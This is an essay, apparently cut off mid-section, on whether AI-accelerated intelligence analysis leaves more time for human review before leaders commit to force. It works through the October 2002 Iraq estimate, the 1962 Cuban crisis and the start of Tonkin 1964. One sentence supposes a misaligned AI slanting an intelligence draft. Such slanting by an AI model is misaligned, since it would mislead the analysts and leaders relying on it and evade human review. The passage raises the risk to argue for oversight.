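# Crisis deadlines and the time left for human review when AI speeds up intelligence analysis

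## How intelligence is checked before leaders decide on force

Before a president orders military action, U.S. intelligence agencies should tell him what they know about the adversary and how sure they are of it. Their most formal way of doing this is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' joint written judgment on one question, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon. Before a draft estimate reaches the president, other agencies contest its wording, officers who handle the sources review them again, and sometimes a separate group argues that the whole judgment is wrong. These checks take people's time, which runs short in a crisis. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that search, translate and draft can shorten the work that comes before the checks. It is an open question whether agencies then spend the saved hours on checking or leaders simply decide sooner.

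Intelligence agencies had to balance care and speed before AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up an Office of National Estimates in 1950 to give presidents the combined knowledge of all agencies and avoid another Pearl Harbor. William Colby, who ran the CIA in 1973, abolished the board in charge of the estimates, complaining that a study he commissioned would arrive after weeks of debate and be "neither timely nor sharp". The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, now produces the estimates. It works under the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the intelligence agencies, a post Congress created in 2004.

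### From request to delivery

Senior executive officials, senior military officers and congressional committee chairs can request a National Intelligence Estimate, and the National Intelligence Council (NIC) can start one itself, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. In a hypothetical case, satellites show tanker trucks arriving at a missile base in Country X, which borders a US ally. The president is considering strikes on the base, and the White House asks the NIC when Country X will attack.

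The NIC officer responsible for the region begins with the *terms of reference*, a short paper that lists the questions, drafting assignments and schedule. Agencies comment on it before anyone writes the estimate, so they can catch a badly framed question early. In the example, a State Department analyst objects that the White House has assumed an attack, and the officer rewrites the question to ask whether Country X is preparing to attack and what else would explain the trucks.

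*Collection*, the gathering of evidence, can expose gaps. If nobody has pictures of a base from the previous spring, analysts can't tell whether the trucks there now are unusual, so an officer might ask for older commercial images. In *processing*, specialists turn raw material into something an analyst can use, by translating intercepted calls or identifying vehicles in photographs. They can also catch misreadings, as when a second linguist listens to a call about a delivery of "fuel" and realizes the speaker meant heating oil for the barracks. *Drafting* exposes gaps in the reasoning because the writer has to put each step on paper. The drafter might notice that the case for expecting an attack assumes crews fuel missiles only when they mean to launch them, and label that as an assumption.

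All checking between this first draft and delivery counts here as *review*. It has four parts: the source check, coordination, red-teaming and senior approval.

In the *source check*, the agencies that gathered the evidence say how much they trust it. After the intelligence failures over Iraq, the NIC began requiring the heads of the main collecting agencies to submit formal assessments of their sources' strengths, weaknesses and credibility, according to the Congressional Research Service. This stage can catch a fabricator, or a single source that analysts have counted twice. In the example, two agencies each have an informant who reports that launch orders have gone out. When their officers compare sources, they find that the two informants are the same man, who has been selling his story to both agencies.

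*Coordination* is the stage at which other agencies read a draft, contest it and agree to its wording or record a dissent. Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz, in the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo for members of Congress, describe agency representatives going through the full text line by line and assigning a level of confidence to each main judgment. The order of the stages varies, and the Council on Foreign Relations places the source check after this meeting. Coordination brings in knowledge that the drafter lacked. For example, a military analyst knows that Country X practises fuelling every April, so the meeting changes "likely" to "roughly even chance". The Belfer Center memo also lists faults in this process: many interests can stall the work, agencies can settle on bland wording that offends none of them, and a shared outlook can unintentionally discourage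 opposing views.

*Red-teaming* means assigning people to attack a judgment, for example by building the best case that it is wrong or that an adversary planted the evidence. A CIA history article, *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, traces the related idea of the devil's advocate to the Catholic Church, where an official documented every possible argument against a candidate for beatification. Red-teaming is meant to catch errors that all the agencies share, which coordination does little to prevent. In the example, the red team compares the times of the photographs with the satellite's schedule, which Country X could have worked out. The trucks are in the open whenever the satellite passes and under cover at other hours, so Country X may want its neighbour to see them.

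For *senior approval*, the NIC reads the final draft and sends it to the National Intelligence Board, which is made up of the agency heads and chaired by the DNI. They can catch a summary that has drifted from the text, and each has to decide whether to stand behind the result. For example, an agency head might notice that the front page still reads "likely", although the body of the estimate now reads "roughly even chance". *Delivery* to the president, senior policymakers and members of Congress gives one more chance to check the estimate, because readers can ask questions. The president might ask what has changed since the agencies closed the text, and the briefer might answer that the trucks left that morning.

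### Key judgments and dissents

An intelligence estimate can run to well over a hundred pages; the classified 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly had about 140. Leaders therefore depend on the *key judgments*, the short summary at the front, which is often the only part they read. A key judgment usually includes both a likelihood and a confidence level. The likelihood is the chance that the event happens, expressed in standard terms, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" meaning 80 to 95 percent. The confidence level describes the evidence behind the judgment. An analyst could write that there is a roughly even chance of an attack by Country X, and then, in a separate sentence, that the agencies have low confidence in this because it depends on one informant. The separation matters because readers can easily confuse "high confidence" with "likely" when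 the two appear together.

An agency that disagrees with an intelligence estimate can record its dissent, traditionally in a footnote, as two agencies did in the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons. The majority gives up little by allowing one, and a president who reads only the summary may never see it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a presidential commission that examined the Iraq failure also pointed out that vague language can hide the fact that the dissenting agency knows more about the subject than the majority does. The NIC has since committed to displaying disagreements prominently in the key judgments and explaining the reasons for them. In its 2007 estimate on Iran, it printed differing views in the body of the text. It also had an outside group test an alternative explanation of the new evidence.

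### Elapsed time and review time

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a July 2004 report by the Senate's intelligence committee described three rough tracks for producing an intelligence estimate. The fast track, used for the Iraq estimate, took two to three weeks, the normal track took four to eight weeks, and the long track took at least two months. These figures describe practice before later reforms, after which estimates took longer. The one on Iran took seventeen months, and by 2009 the Belfer Center gave the normal duration as several months or even more than a year. Four to eight weeks is therefore probably too optimistic a figure for current practice.

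All of these are elapsed times, counted from request to delivery. They can differ greatly from *review time*, the working hours that people have for review. For example, a fast-track estimate might take 15 working days (the numbers here are invented but plausible). The terms of reference take 2 days, gathering and drafting take 8, and review gets the remaining 5. A reviewer who can spare three hours a day has 15 hours. If AI cuts gathering and drafting to 2 days and the delivery date stays the same, review grows to 11 days and the same reviewer has 33 hours. If the agencies instead deliver as soon as they can, the estimate reaches the president on day 9 and the reviewer still has 15 hours.

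Which of these happens depends partly on the *crisis deadline*, the moment after which a judgment can no longer affect the decision it should inform. Either an adversary's actions or a leader may set this deadline.

### What law and professional standards require

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", or red-teaming, of the information and conclusions in intelligence products "as appropriate". The U.S. Code shows no later amendment to this provision, Section 1017. Congress did not specify which products need a red team, how long the team should have, or whether it must finish before the product is delivered. An agency that skipped red-teaming in a crisis could therefore argue that it had complied with the law.

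The DNI has firmer duties under the main U.S. Code provision on analysis. The DNI must ensure that agencies regularly conduct competitive analysis of one another's products, and that substantial differences in judgment reach policymakers and appear in the written text. In December 2022 Congress changed the DNI's duty to "encourage" sound analytic methods into a duty to "require" them, and added the duty to document differences in the product itself. In December 2025 Congress relettered the provision from (h) to (g) without changing these duties. The U.S. Code section on the National Intelligence Council requires the council to include agencies' alternative views in its estimates.

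Congress also requires the DNI to appoint someone who regularly examines finished products for their sourcing, their treatment of uncertainty and their use of alternative analyses. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* bars this person from taking part in producing any of them. This separation protects independence, but it also means that the examination can only improve later estimates, not stop a wrong one from being delivered. In December 2025 Congress added a yearly survey of intelligence staff on the objectivity of analysis. It also removed the annual briefings at which the DNI reported the results of these examinations to the congressional intelligence committees, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

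Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the detailed professional rules. The standards date from 2007, and the Director approved them again in January 2015 and June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Technical amendments since 2015 have added yearly training for analysts and strengthened the position of an ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. All analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine standards of craft. Several of the nine correspond to the stages of review. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and point out significant disagreements between agencies. They must also identify and assess plausible alternative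 hypotheses, above all when uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have grave results, and both are usually true of a decision to go to war.

The directive allows for haste, however. Analysts must deliver in time for the reader to act, and they apply all the standards in a manner suited to the product's "production timeline". An analyst with two days can therefore comply while examining alternatives much less thoroughly than one with two months. Neither the directive nor section 1017 sets a minimum number of hours for review. This is defensible, because a fixed minimum could delay a warning of an imminent attack, but it means the amount of review in a crisis depends on what managers and leaders allow at the time.

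Checking intelligence also depends on whether the agencies take part. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump* said that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the NIC in 2025. One official said it had resumed on some of them in recent months, and a CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully". An agency that doesn't co-author an assessment can still contest the draft during coordination, but the dispute reduced the number of assessments that combine the agencies' views. In October 2026, Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* still described relations between the ODNI and the CIA as tense.

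### The argument from speed to error

This section is about the *commitment to force*, the decision to begin military action. It differs from *targeting*, which is choosing and approving what to strike after leaders have decided on or begun military action. Deciding whether to attack Country X at all is a commitment to force, while choosing between its fuel depot and its launch pads is targeting. A targeting error can kill the wrong people, but a commander who learns of it can still correct the next strike. A commitment to force often depends on a few broad judgments, and leaders can rarely reverse it.

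AI affects review of these judgments in ways other than speed. Reviewers may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt doubt. A *misaligned AI*, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could also slant a draft, and human review is one place where someone might notice.

The worry about speed itself can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

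1. AI shortens the stages before review far more than it shortens review itself.
2. The time saved does not go to review.
3. The lost review would have caught serious errors.
4. Leaders would have heeded it.

Therefore AI speed makes commitment to force on wrong intelligence more likely.

In the calculation above, delivery on day 9 leaves the reviewer the same 15 hours as without AI. The time "lost" is the 18 extra hours that the old delivery date would have allowed. The agencies also give up six working days in which new evidence could have arrived, as it did in June 2007, when fresh intelligence on Iran prompted a last-minute review of the estimate. The conclusion is stronger if review falls below its old level, for instance because a president who has seen a draft in two days expects the final text in four. It is also stronger if machine drafts contain errors of their own that take people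 longer to find.

Faster analysis can also help. When the slower process would have produced no estimate before the crisis deadline, a quick estimate with thin review may still be better than none. The concern about lost review time therefore applies most strongly to crises in which the agencies could have delivered a properly reviewed estimate in time anyway.

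## The October 2002 Iraq estimate and its three-week deadline

The October 2002 Iraq estimate is a well-documented case that bears on the argument's third premise, that the lost review would have caught serious errors. The agencies took about three weeks in September 2002 to write this estimate of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, known as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), while Congress was debating whether to authorize a war with Iraq. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, a search team called the Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpile, no substantial chemical stockpile and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. These findings appear in the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), written by a panel that the president had asked to explain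 the failure. Several inquiries considered how much the deadline contributed to the failure.

### From the senators' letters to the votes on force

The intelligence agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes, and their last joint assessment of them dated from December 2000. On 9 September 2002 Senator Richard Durbin, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, asked for one from George Tenet, who as Director of Central Intelligence led both the CIA and the intelligence agencies as a whole. The committee's chairman, Bob Graham, also wrote to Tenet the next day, as did Carl Levin on 17 September. Dianne Feinstein wrote to President George W. Bush on 13 September. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), members worried that they would soon have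 to vote on an Iraq resolution without an estimate.

At a hearing on 17 September, Tenet answered that several estimates on missile threats had already covered Iraq's weapons, and that he saw the president six mornings a week. By then he had ordered the new estimate. In a memoir passage that National Review quotes, he wrote that he "reluctantly agreed" to it on 12 September and called the work a "crash project".

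Four NIC officers divided the subject among themselves. To save time, they began with language from existing papers, and the finished text built on twelve earlier products. They sent a draft to the agencies on Monday 23 September, and analysts met for a full day on Wednesday 25 September to argue over it. A senior State Department analyst later described a two-day meeting, but the committee's chronology lists only one day, and the WMD Commission also describes a single long session. A second draft went out on 26 September. The board of agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October, and the NIC printed it the same day.

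Congress received the classified estimate the evening before a closed Senate hearing on 2 October, according to NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. On 4 October the CIA released an unclassified "white paper", which members wanted for the floor debates. On 10 October the House voted 296 to 133 to authorize force, and the Senate followed by 77 to 23 early on 11 October.

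Tenet's order left the agencies 19 days. Gathering and drafting took 11 days, and review took 8. The NIC officer who managed the estimate told the WMD Commission that review and coordination alone normally take at least a month. Analysts had two days to read the draft of what became a ninety-page document before they met to agree on it.

The NIC also skipped its usual review by a panel of outside experts. Its vice chairman told Senate staff that outsiders would only have formed an "amen chorus", because nobody held different views. He may have been right about the experts he would have called, since other major intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons. If so, the panel would have added days to the schedule and changed the estimate little.

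No one has produced a document that set 1 October as the due date. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* reports that, according to the NIC's vice chairman, the CIA's congressional affairs office and the committee worked out the date between them. Neither had a record of this. The WMD Commission wrote instead that Durbin's letter of 9 September had asked for publication within three weeks, but the passages of the letter that the committee quoted contain no date. If the committee's account is right, an informal understanding between two offices determined how long the agencies had to check their evidence before a vote on war.

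The agencies could also have started earlier. On 22 July 2002 the committee's chairman asked Tenet for an estimate on covert action that would include an assessment of Iraq's weapons. The CIA's congressional affairs office did not pass the request to the NIC officers who covered them. The officer who managed the October estimate told the WMD Commission that he could have begun in July if he had known of the committee's interest. The chairman's request came seven weeks before Durbin's letter, which left the agencies three weeks to produce the estimate.

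### What the analysts said haste had cost

Senate staff asked analysts from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau about the pace. Many of them thought the pace had made the estimate worse.

They most often described losing caveats from the key judgments. One sentence there read "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that this sentence should have included caveats that appeared in the body of the text, and a CIA chemical weapons analyst would have preferred it to begin with "we judge that". She also objected to the claim that Iraq had rebuilt its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons. Her office thought the weapons programme benefited from the rebuilding but was not the reason for it. A State Department analyst said "we failed in adequately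 coordinating the key judgments" and that more time would have brought them into line with the body of the text.

The WMD Commission traced some of these lost caveats to confusion in the drafting of the white paper. The NIC normally derives a public summary from a finished classified estimate, but it had been drafting a public paper since May 2002, at the White House's request, and it worked on both documents at once. When staff later tried to make the two texts agree, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the key judgments.

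The body of the estimate also stated that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore and yellowcake, which is concentrated ore, and mentioned a reported deal with Niger. A CIA nuclear analyst said he wished they had put a caveat on this statement, and that the fast pace had contributed to their missing it. The State Department's bureau had written that claims of Iraqi pursuit of uranium in Africa were "highly dubious". While formatting the final version, NIC staff moved the discussion of another subject into an annex and by mistake moved this sentence with it, about 60 pages from the claim it disputed. The bureau's analysts had the reformatted draft from 26 September and sent further edits to their own text on 30 September, but did not notice the move.

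Within days, senior CIA officials also expressed doubts. On 2 October the agency's deputy director told senators that the African reports were not "very credible", and on 6 October the CIA advised the White House to cut the claim from a presidential speech because the evidence was weak. But the Senate committee found that another CIA office repeated the Niger report that month in a classified handbook for policymakers.

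Haste probably also kept a dissent out of the estimate. The key judgments described a small Iraqi drone as "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", and the Air Force disagreed in a footnote. A State Department analyst also disagreed, but his bureau did not join the footnote. Asked why, he told the Senate committee that "it's probably an example of the speed of the process".

The most damaging omission may have been the debate over high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA and DIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which has the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for something else, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had wanted them for 81-millimetre rockets. An interagency committee of nuclear specialists tried several times to meet about the dispute in the weeks before the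 coordination meeting, but never did. One Energy Department analyst said that estimates normally take four to six months, with "a little bit of blood on the floor", and that much good scientific debate did not occur this time.

That debate might have exposed a flaw in the agencies' agreement on the nuclear programme, which the WMD Commission described. The CIA and the Energy Department reached the same conclusion by reasoning that could not be combined:

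| | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Is the other evidence enough without the tubes? | Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |

The CIA and the Energy Department both concluded that Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons program, but each rejected a step that the other's reasoning depended on. If the Energy Department was right about the aluminum tubes and the CIA was right about the rest of the evidence, the conclusion had no support. The estimate's phrase "most agencies believe" hid this from readers. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the conclusion itself.

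Many of the analysts who complained about the pace also said their main conclusions would have been the same with more time. A CIA chemical weapons analyst said there were "none of the bottom lines we would have changed". A CIA missile analyst said his colleagues could hardly argue with passages taken from their own earlier publications. An Energy Department analyst thought the estimate had turned out fair because his department had got its position on the tubes into print.

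This testimony deserves some weight, since analysts who had been badly wrong had an incentive to blame the deadline, and most did not. But they knew only what they themselves would have concluded after another two months with the same evidence and colleagues, not what a sceptical newcomer would have found.

### The official verdicts

In Conclusion 88, the Senate committee faulted the agencies for not recognizing that Iraq warranted an estimate and for not starting one before senators asked. In Conclusion 89, it accepted that more time might have let analysts correct "some minor inaccuracies", but it did not believe that the short deadline caused any of the fundamental analytical flaws.

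The WMD Commission reached nearly the same result in its Conclusion 24. It called the time pressure "unfortunate and perhaps avoidable" but found that it had not substantially affected the judgments. The commission was somewhat more worried about quality than the committee. It said the rushed schedule may have damaged the exchange of views at the meeting. It left open whether convening the nuclear specialists would have changed anything, but thought they might at least have made the dispute over the tubes clearer to readers.

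Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), retired senior intelligence officers whom the CIA had hired to review its performance, were harsher about the document in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*. Three drafters had each written a separate section from a mixed collection of earlier papers, under an unusually tight deadline, which made consistent standards of evidence "next to impossible". Yet the reviewers too doubted that slower work would have corrected the conclusions. If policymakers had been less intensely interested, they wrote, analysts might have been more willing to examine their assumptions, but this would probably not have changed longstanding, firmly held judgments. Brookings (2016) went further and rejected the complaint that the estimate was rushed.

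Some of the people involved gave the deadline a larger share of the blame. In interviews for FRONTLINE's *The October '02 National Intelligence Estimate*, John Brennan, then a senior CIA official, blamed it for some of the mistakes and for "the due diligence that didn't take place". He said that a lot of older reporting went into the estimate and nobody rechecked it. David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group, thought that time pressure explained part of the poor result but that the lack of information explained more. Tenet wrote in his memoir that with an earlier start the agencies would have done better at showing what they did and did not know, a claim about how the estimate expressed uncertainty rather than about its conclusions.

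Whether Conclusion 89 is right depends on what counts as minor. The same committee found in Conclusion 1 that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. In Conclusion 2 it criticized the agencies for presenting their judgments as known facts. Several analysts said that with more time they would have put the missing caveats into the key judgments. If they were right, more time would have let them correct part of what the committee regarded as a central failure.

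The committee can fairly reply that adding "we judge" to a sentence would have marked it as an inference, but readers still would not have known that the agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on these weapons after 1998. Analysts would have stated this gap plainly in the summary only if they had seen it as a reason for doubt, and in 2002 most of them saw it as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things.

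### Errors that time repairs and errors that outlast it

Extra review time fixes an error when someone in the review already knows about it and only needs a chance to point it out. The CIA's chemical and biological analysts knew that the word "has" was too strong. The State Department's analysts knew that their uranium dissent belonged beside the uranium claim, and one of them knew that he agreed with the Air Force. A second meeting, or a day spent comparing the summary with the text, would probably have corrected all of this. Such corrections take hours rather than months. The CIA chemical analyst asked only for a chance to reread the draft after all the agencies had made their changes.

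Extra time does much less to correct an assumption that every participant shares, because nobody has an objection to raise. Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and, before 1991, hidden a nuclear programme whose discovery surprised the agencies, so analysts reasonably suspected that it was hiding weapons programmes again. The WMD Commission described how this suspicion hardened into a presumption, until analysts in effect required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They dismissed Iraqi statements that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story" and treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

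The Senate committee found no sign that anyone in the agencies had tried to question the basic assumption or had used red teams or devil's advocates to test it. According to the committee, the assumption was so strongly held that nobody felt the need for such tools. It had been in place since inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and analysts who had not questioned it in nearly four years probably would not have done so with ten more weeks.

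The claim that Iraq made germ weapons in mobile laboratories presents a different obstacle. Nearly all the information behind it came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account. American officers had no direct access to him because Germany's intelligence service was handling him. In this case some people did know that his account was doubtful, but they were not at the meeting. Tyler Drumheller, who headed the CIA's European division at the time of the estimate, told FRONTLINE that the head of the German service had warned as early as September 2000 that he could not confirm the defector's story. The DIA issued more than a hundred reports from Curveball.

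The CIA's operations branch held cables that questioned the credibility of Curveball and of a second source on the laboratories, but it did not circulate them to most of the analysts who needed them. According to the WMD Commission, the people who coordinated the estimate did not know how heavily its biological judgments depended on Curveball. Drumheller said that Tenet asked for a check on Curveball only in late September, when the estimate was almost finished. The German doubts had not entered the discussion in two years. The reviewers lacked access to the officers who held the doubts, and a longer schedule alone would not have given them that access.

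The estimate also contained information from another source whom the agencies had already identified as a fabricator. Comparing the estimate's sources with the list of discredited ones would have caught this, and might have taken a day. The commission blamed the lack of a uniform rule requiring agencies to recall reports once they discovered that a source was lying. The source assessments that the NIC introduced after the Iraq failure address this problem more directly than a later deadline would have.

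Errors could also build up from one paper to the next, a process the Senate committee called "layering". The estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at up to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year. This rested largely on a judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment rested largely on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Each paper repeated the previous conclusion without its uncertainty. A reviewer with time could have traced the chain back to the truck, but only if someone had given her that task. Such chains are harder to see when drafters work from finished papers, as the NIC's officers did to save days. A language model that drafts from an archive of old assessments would pose a similar risk.

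Haste and shared assumptions can also reinforce each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* described differences between the classified estimate and the public white paper. The white paper dropped the phrase "although we have little specific information", which had introduced the figure for the chemical stockpile. It also omitted the Air Force's footnote on drones and added "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to a sentence on germ weapons. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's vice chairman, found it highly significant that the changes "broke all in one direction", toward a more dangerous Iraq.

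Carelessness caused by haste should have produced errors that understated the threat as well as errors that overstated it. Part of the one-sided pattern has an innocent explanation. Officials told the committee that they had removed "we judge" and "we assess" for reasons of style, because the paper was to speak for the whole government. Removing those hedges made the threat sound more certain. But the phrase about the homeland was added, and a committee aide said that Tenet and the acting head of the NIC could not explain who had inserted it. Editors who expected Iraq to be dangerous were probably slower to notice mistakes that made it look dangerous. More time would have given them more chances to notice those mistakes, but it would not have removed the expectation.

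### What a three-month estimate would probably have said

NIC officers told Senate staff that they would ideally have about three months to produce an estimate. Three months from Tenet's order would have been mid-December 2002, two months after the votes in Congress and three months before the invasion. The record of that autumn gives some idea of what evidence would have arrived by then and how analysts would have treated it.

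On 9 October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of documents on the supposed uranium deal with Niger. A State Department analyst almost immediately became suspicious and pointed out a "funky" stamp to his colleagues. The documents turned out to be forgeries. A December estimate might therefore have dropped the Niger claim or printed it next to a strong objection. This would have mattered for the president's State of the Union address in January 2003, but the estimate's main nuclear conclusion would not have changed. Analysts had already kept the uranium reports out of the key judgments because they considered them inessential to the case.

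United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November. They visited a serum and vaccine institute that the estimate had named as able to make biological agents, and found no evidence of weapons work there. Nuclear inspectors found that the aluminium tubes fitted Iraq's explanation that they were for artillery rockets. Some of these results may have come too late for a mid-December text, but the agencies kept their judgments even with months to consider them. The Senate committee recorded that analysts attributed the findings at the institute to the inspectors' inexperience, and that the CIA issued reports rejecting the nuclear inspectors' conclusion.

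Serious doubts about Curveball also became known inside the agencies between October and February. Nobody passed them to Secretary of State Colin Powell, even though he was trying to remove weak material from his 5 February 2003 speech to the United Nations. If the estimate had been due in December, its drafters might not have heard the doubts either.

A three-month estimate would therefore probably have said that the agencies *judged* Iraq to have chemical and biological weapons, and that they had little specific information about the amounts. The chemical figure might have been lower. Two Army analysts thought the stockpile was still within the earlier range of 10 to 100 tons, although the WMD Commission noted that they or the DIA, which represented them, had passed up several chances to dissent even on the short schedule. The drone footnote would have had a second signature, and the disagreement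 about the tubes would have been easier to follow. But the main conclusion would have been the same. In August 2003, five months after the invasion, Tenet still stood by the judgments in *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (2003) and described them as consistent over many years.

The nuclear judgment is the one most likely to have changed with more time, because specialists inside the government already doubted it and the case for it had the logical gap described above. But the agencies had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001 without agreement. The CIA had run its own tests without inviting the Energy Department. A CIA analyst explained, "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". An Energy Department participant said that his department did not want to state before a war that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its nuclear programme.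 The main sceptics on the tubes were therefore unwilling to draw the conclusion that their doubts allowed. Another ten weeks might have produced a better-argued disagreement, with most agencies on the same side as before.

The extra weeks could have changed the outcome if somebody had used them to search for contrary evidence, which nobody did in September. In late October 2003 Senate staff asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted their views on Iraq, such as signs that it had abandoned its germ weapons programme. The agencies supplied it about a month later, in late November. The failure was obvious by then, which must have made the searchers more willing, but the agencies still reported during the search that they had found six more volumes of material supporting their original judgments. A red team given the same task in the autumn of 2002 would have had the contrary intelligence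 to work with. It would still have needed the CIA's closely held cables on Curveball, and a president or Congress prepared to read a minority argument.

If an AI system had cut the 11 days of gathering and drafting in September 2002 to 2, and the agencies had kept their 1 October deadline, reviewers would have had 17 days instead of 8. That would have allowed a second coordination meeting, a session of the nuclear specialists and a careful comparison of the key judgments with the text, so the estimate would have been more candid about its uncertainty. Seventeen days would still have been less than the month that the NIC's own officer considered the minimum for review. Reviewers would have spent part of that time examining the assumption that Iraq had the weapons only if a manager had ordered it, and in 2002 none did.

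## What sets a crisis deadline and whether leaders wait

The agencies that wrote the 2002 Iraq estimate worked to a due date because Congress was about to vote, though nobody recorded the date. In other crises, missile construction, a president's wish to be on television that night, or one man's movements have set the pace. The source of the deadline determines whether faster analysis gives reviewers more time or only leads to an earlier decision. It also matters for the argument's fourth premise, that leaders would have heeded a better-checked judgment, because a leader who picks the date himself may have stopped listening before that date.

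### Three kinds of deadline

An *adversary deadline* comes from events that the leader doesn't control. If the crews in Country X will finish fuelling their missiles on Friday, a strike after Friday may come too late to stop a launch. Faster analysis can't change that date, but if analysts recognize the fuelling a day earlier, reviewers gain a day. AI should therefore help most with deadlines of this kind. Fast surveillance can also create adversary deadlines. If an analyst learns where an enemy leader will be tomorrow morning, the president has only until then to act on it.

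A *political deadline* comes from a vote, a law or an agreement with an end date. Analysts don't control it either, and they can use the time they save for review as long as managers hold the draft until the deadline. The longer-term effect is less certain. Senators who know that an estimate takes three weeks have to ask for it at least three weeks before they vote. If they come to believe it takes three days, they may ask later or vote sooner.

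A *leader's deadline* is a date that the leader chooses and can change. Faster analysis moves this kind of deadline earlier more easily than other kinds, because waiting for the analysis may be one of the leader's few reasons to delay. Leaders also postpone such dates for other reasons. In the summer of 2026, a reporter told President Donald Trump that he had called off air strikes on Iran at least five times since April to negotiate. Trump answered, in an exchange broadcast by PBS, that he wanted "to give them every last chance".

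Leaders have a reason to present a deadline they chose as one the adversary imposed, because people are more likely to support acting now if they think they have no choice. The claim that an adversary has set a deadline is an intelligence judgment and needs checking like any other.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba. The next day photo interpreters found Soviet missile sites in the pictures, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October. On 22 October he announced the discovery on television, along with a naval blockade that he called a quarantine.

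The main deadline was when the Soviet crews would have their missiles ready, because after that an American air strike might provoke a launch against American cities. Analysts first thought the crews needed about two weeks, but by the end of the week they believed some missiles could already be fired. The second limit was how long the story would stay secret. Reporters had much of it by the weekend, and Kennedy asked their publishers to hold it.

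On the first day most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike, and he said that the United States would certainly take out the missiles. The interpreters had correctly identified where the missile sites were. Kennedy and his advisers spent the extra days mainly examining what a strike would lead to. Some advisers objected that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor. The CIA's estimates board, which Colby later abolished, issued special estimates on 19 and 20 October about how Moscow would respond to different American actions. Kennedy settled on the blockade on 20 October, so the second estimate can hardly have had much influence. On 21 October the general who would have led the air strike told Kennedy that he couldn't promise to destroy every missile.

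In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. Leaders tend to speak well of decisions that worked, but his secret recordings of the 16 October meetings confirm the early lean towards a strike.

Even with the extra days, American officials did not discover that the Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times their estimate, and nuclear weapons for use against an invasion force. They learned this only decades later. Kennedy escaped the consequences of these errors because he had chosen a first step that left him other options. Time for deliberation can therefore protect a leader even from mistakes that no reviewer catches, a benefit missing from the third premise.

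AI image analysis might have saved part of the day that the interpreters took, but the longer delay came before the flight. No U-2 had photographed western Cuba for more than five weeks, partly because of bad weather and partly because officials feared losing a plane to new Soviet air defences. The CIA's estimators had also judged in September that Moscow probably would not put missiles there.

The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for decisions on war and foreign policy. In *How the National Security Council typically functions* (2026), Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, writes that Kennedy kept the talks secret but included everyone on the NSC who had a stake in the outcome. He says Kennedy also consulted outside experts on the Soviet Union.

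### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

President Lyndon Johnson decided much faster. North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox on 2 August 1964, an attack the U.S. Naval Institute (2008) treats as beyond doubt. On the night of 4 August, in bad weather, the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack. It was morning in Washington, and by early afternoon Johnson had decided to retaliate.

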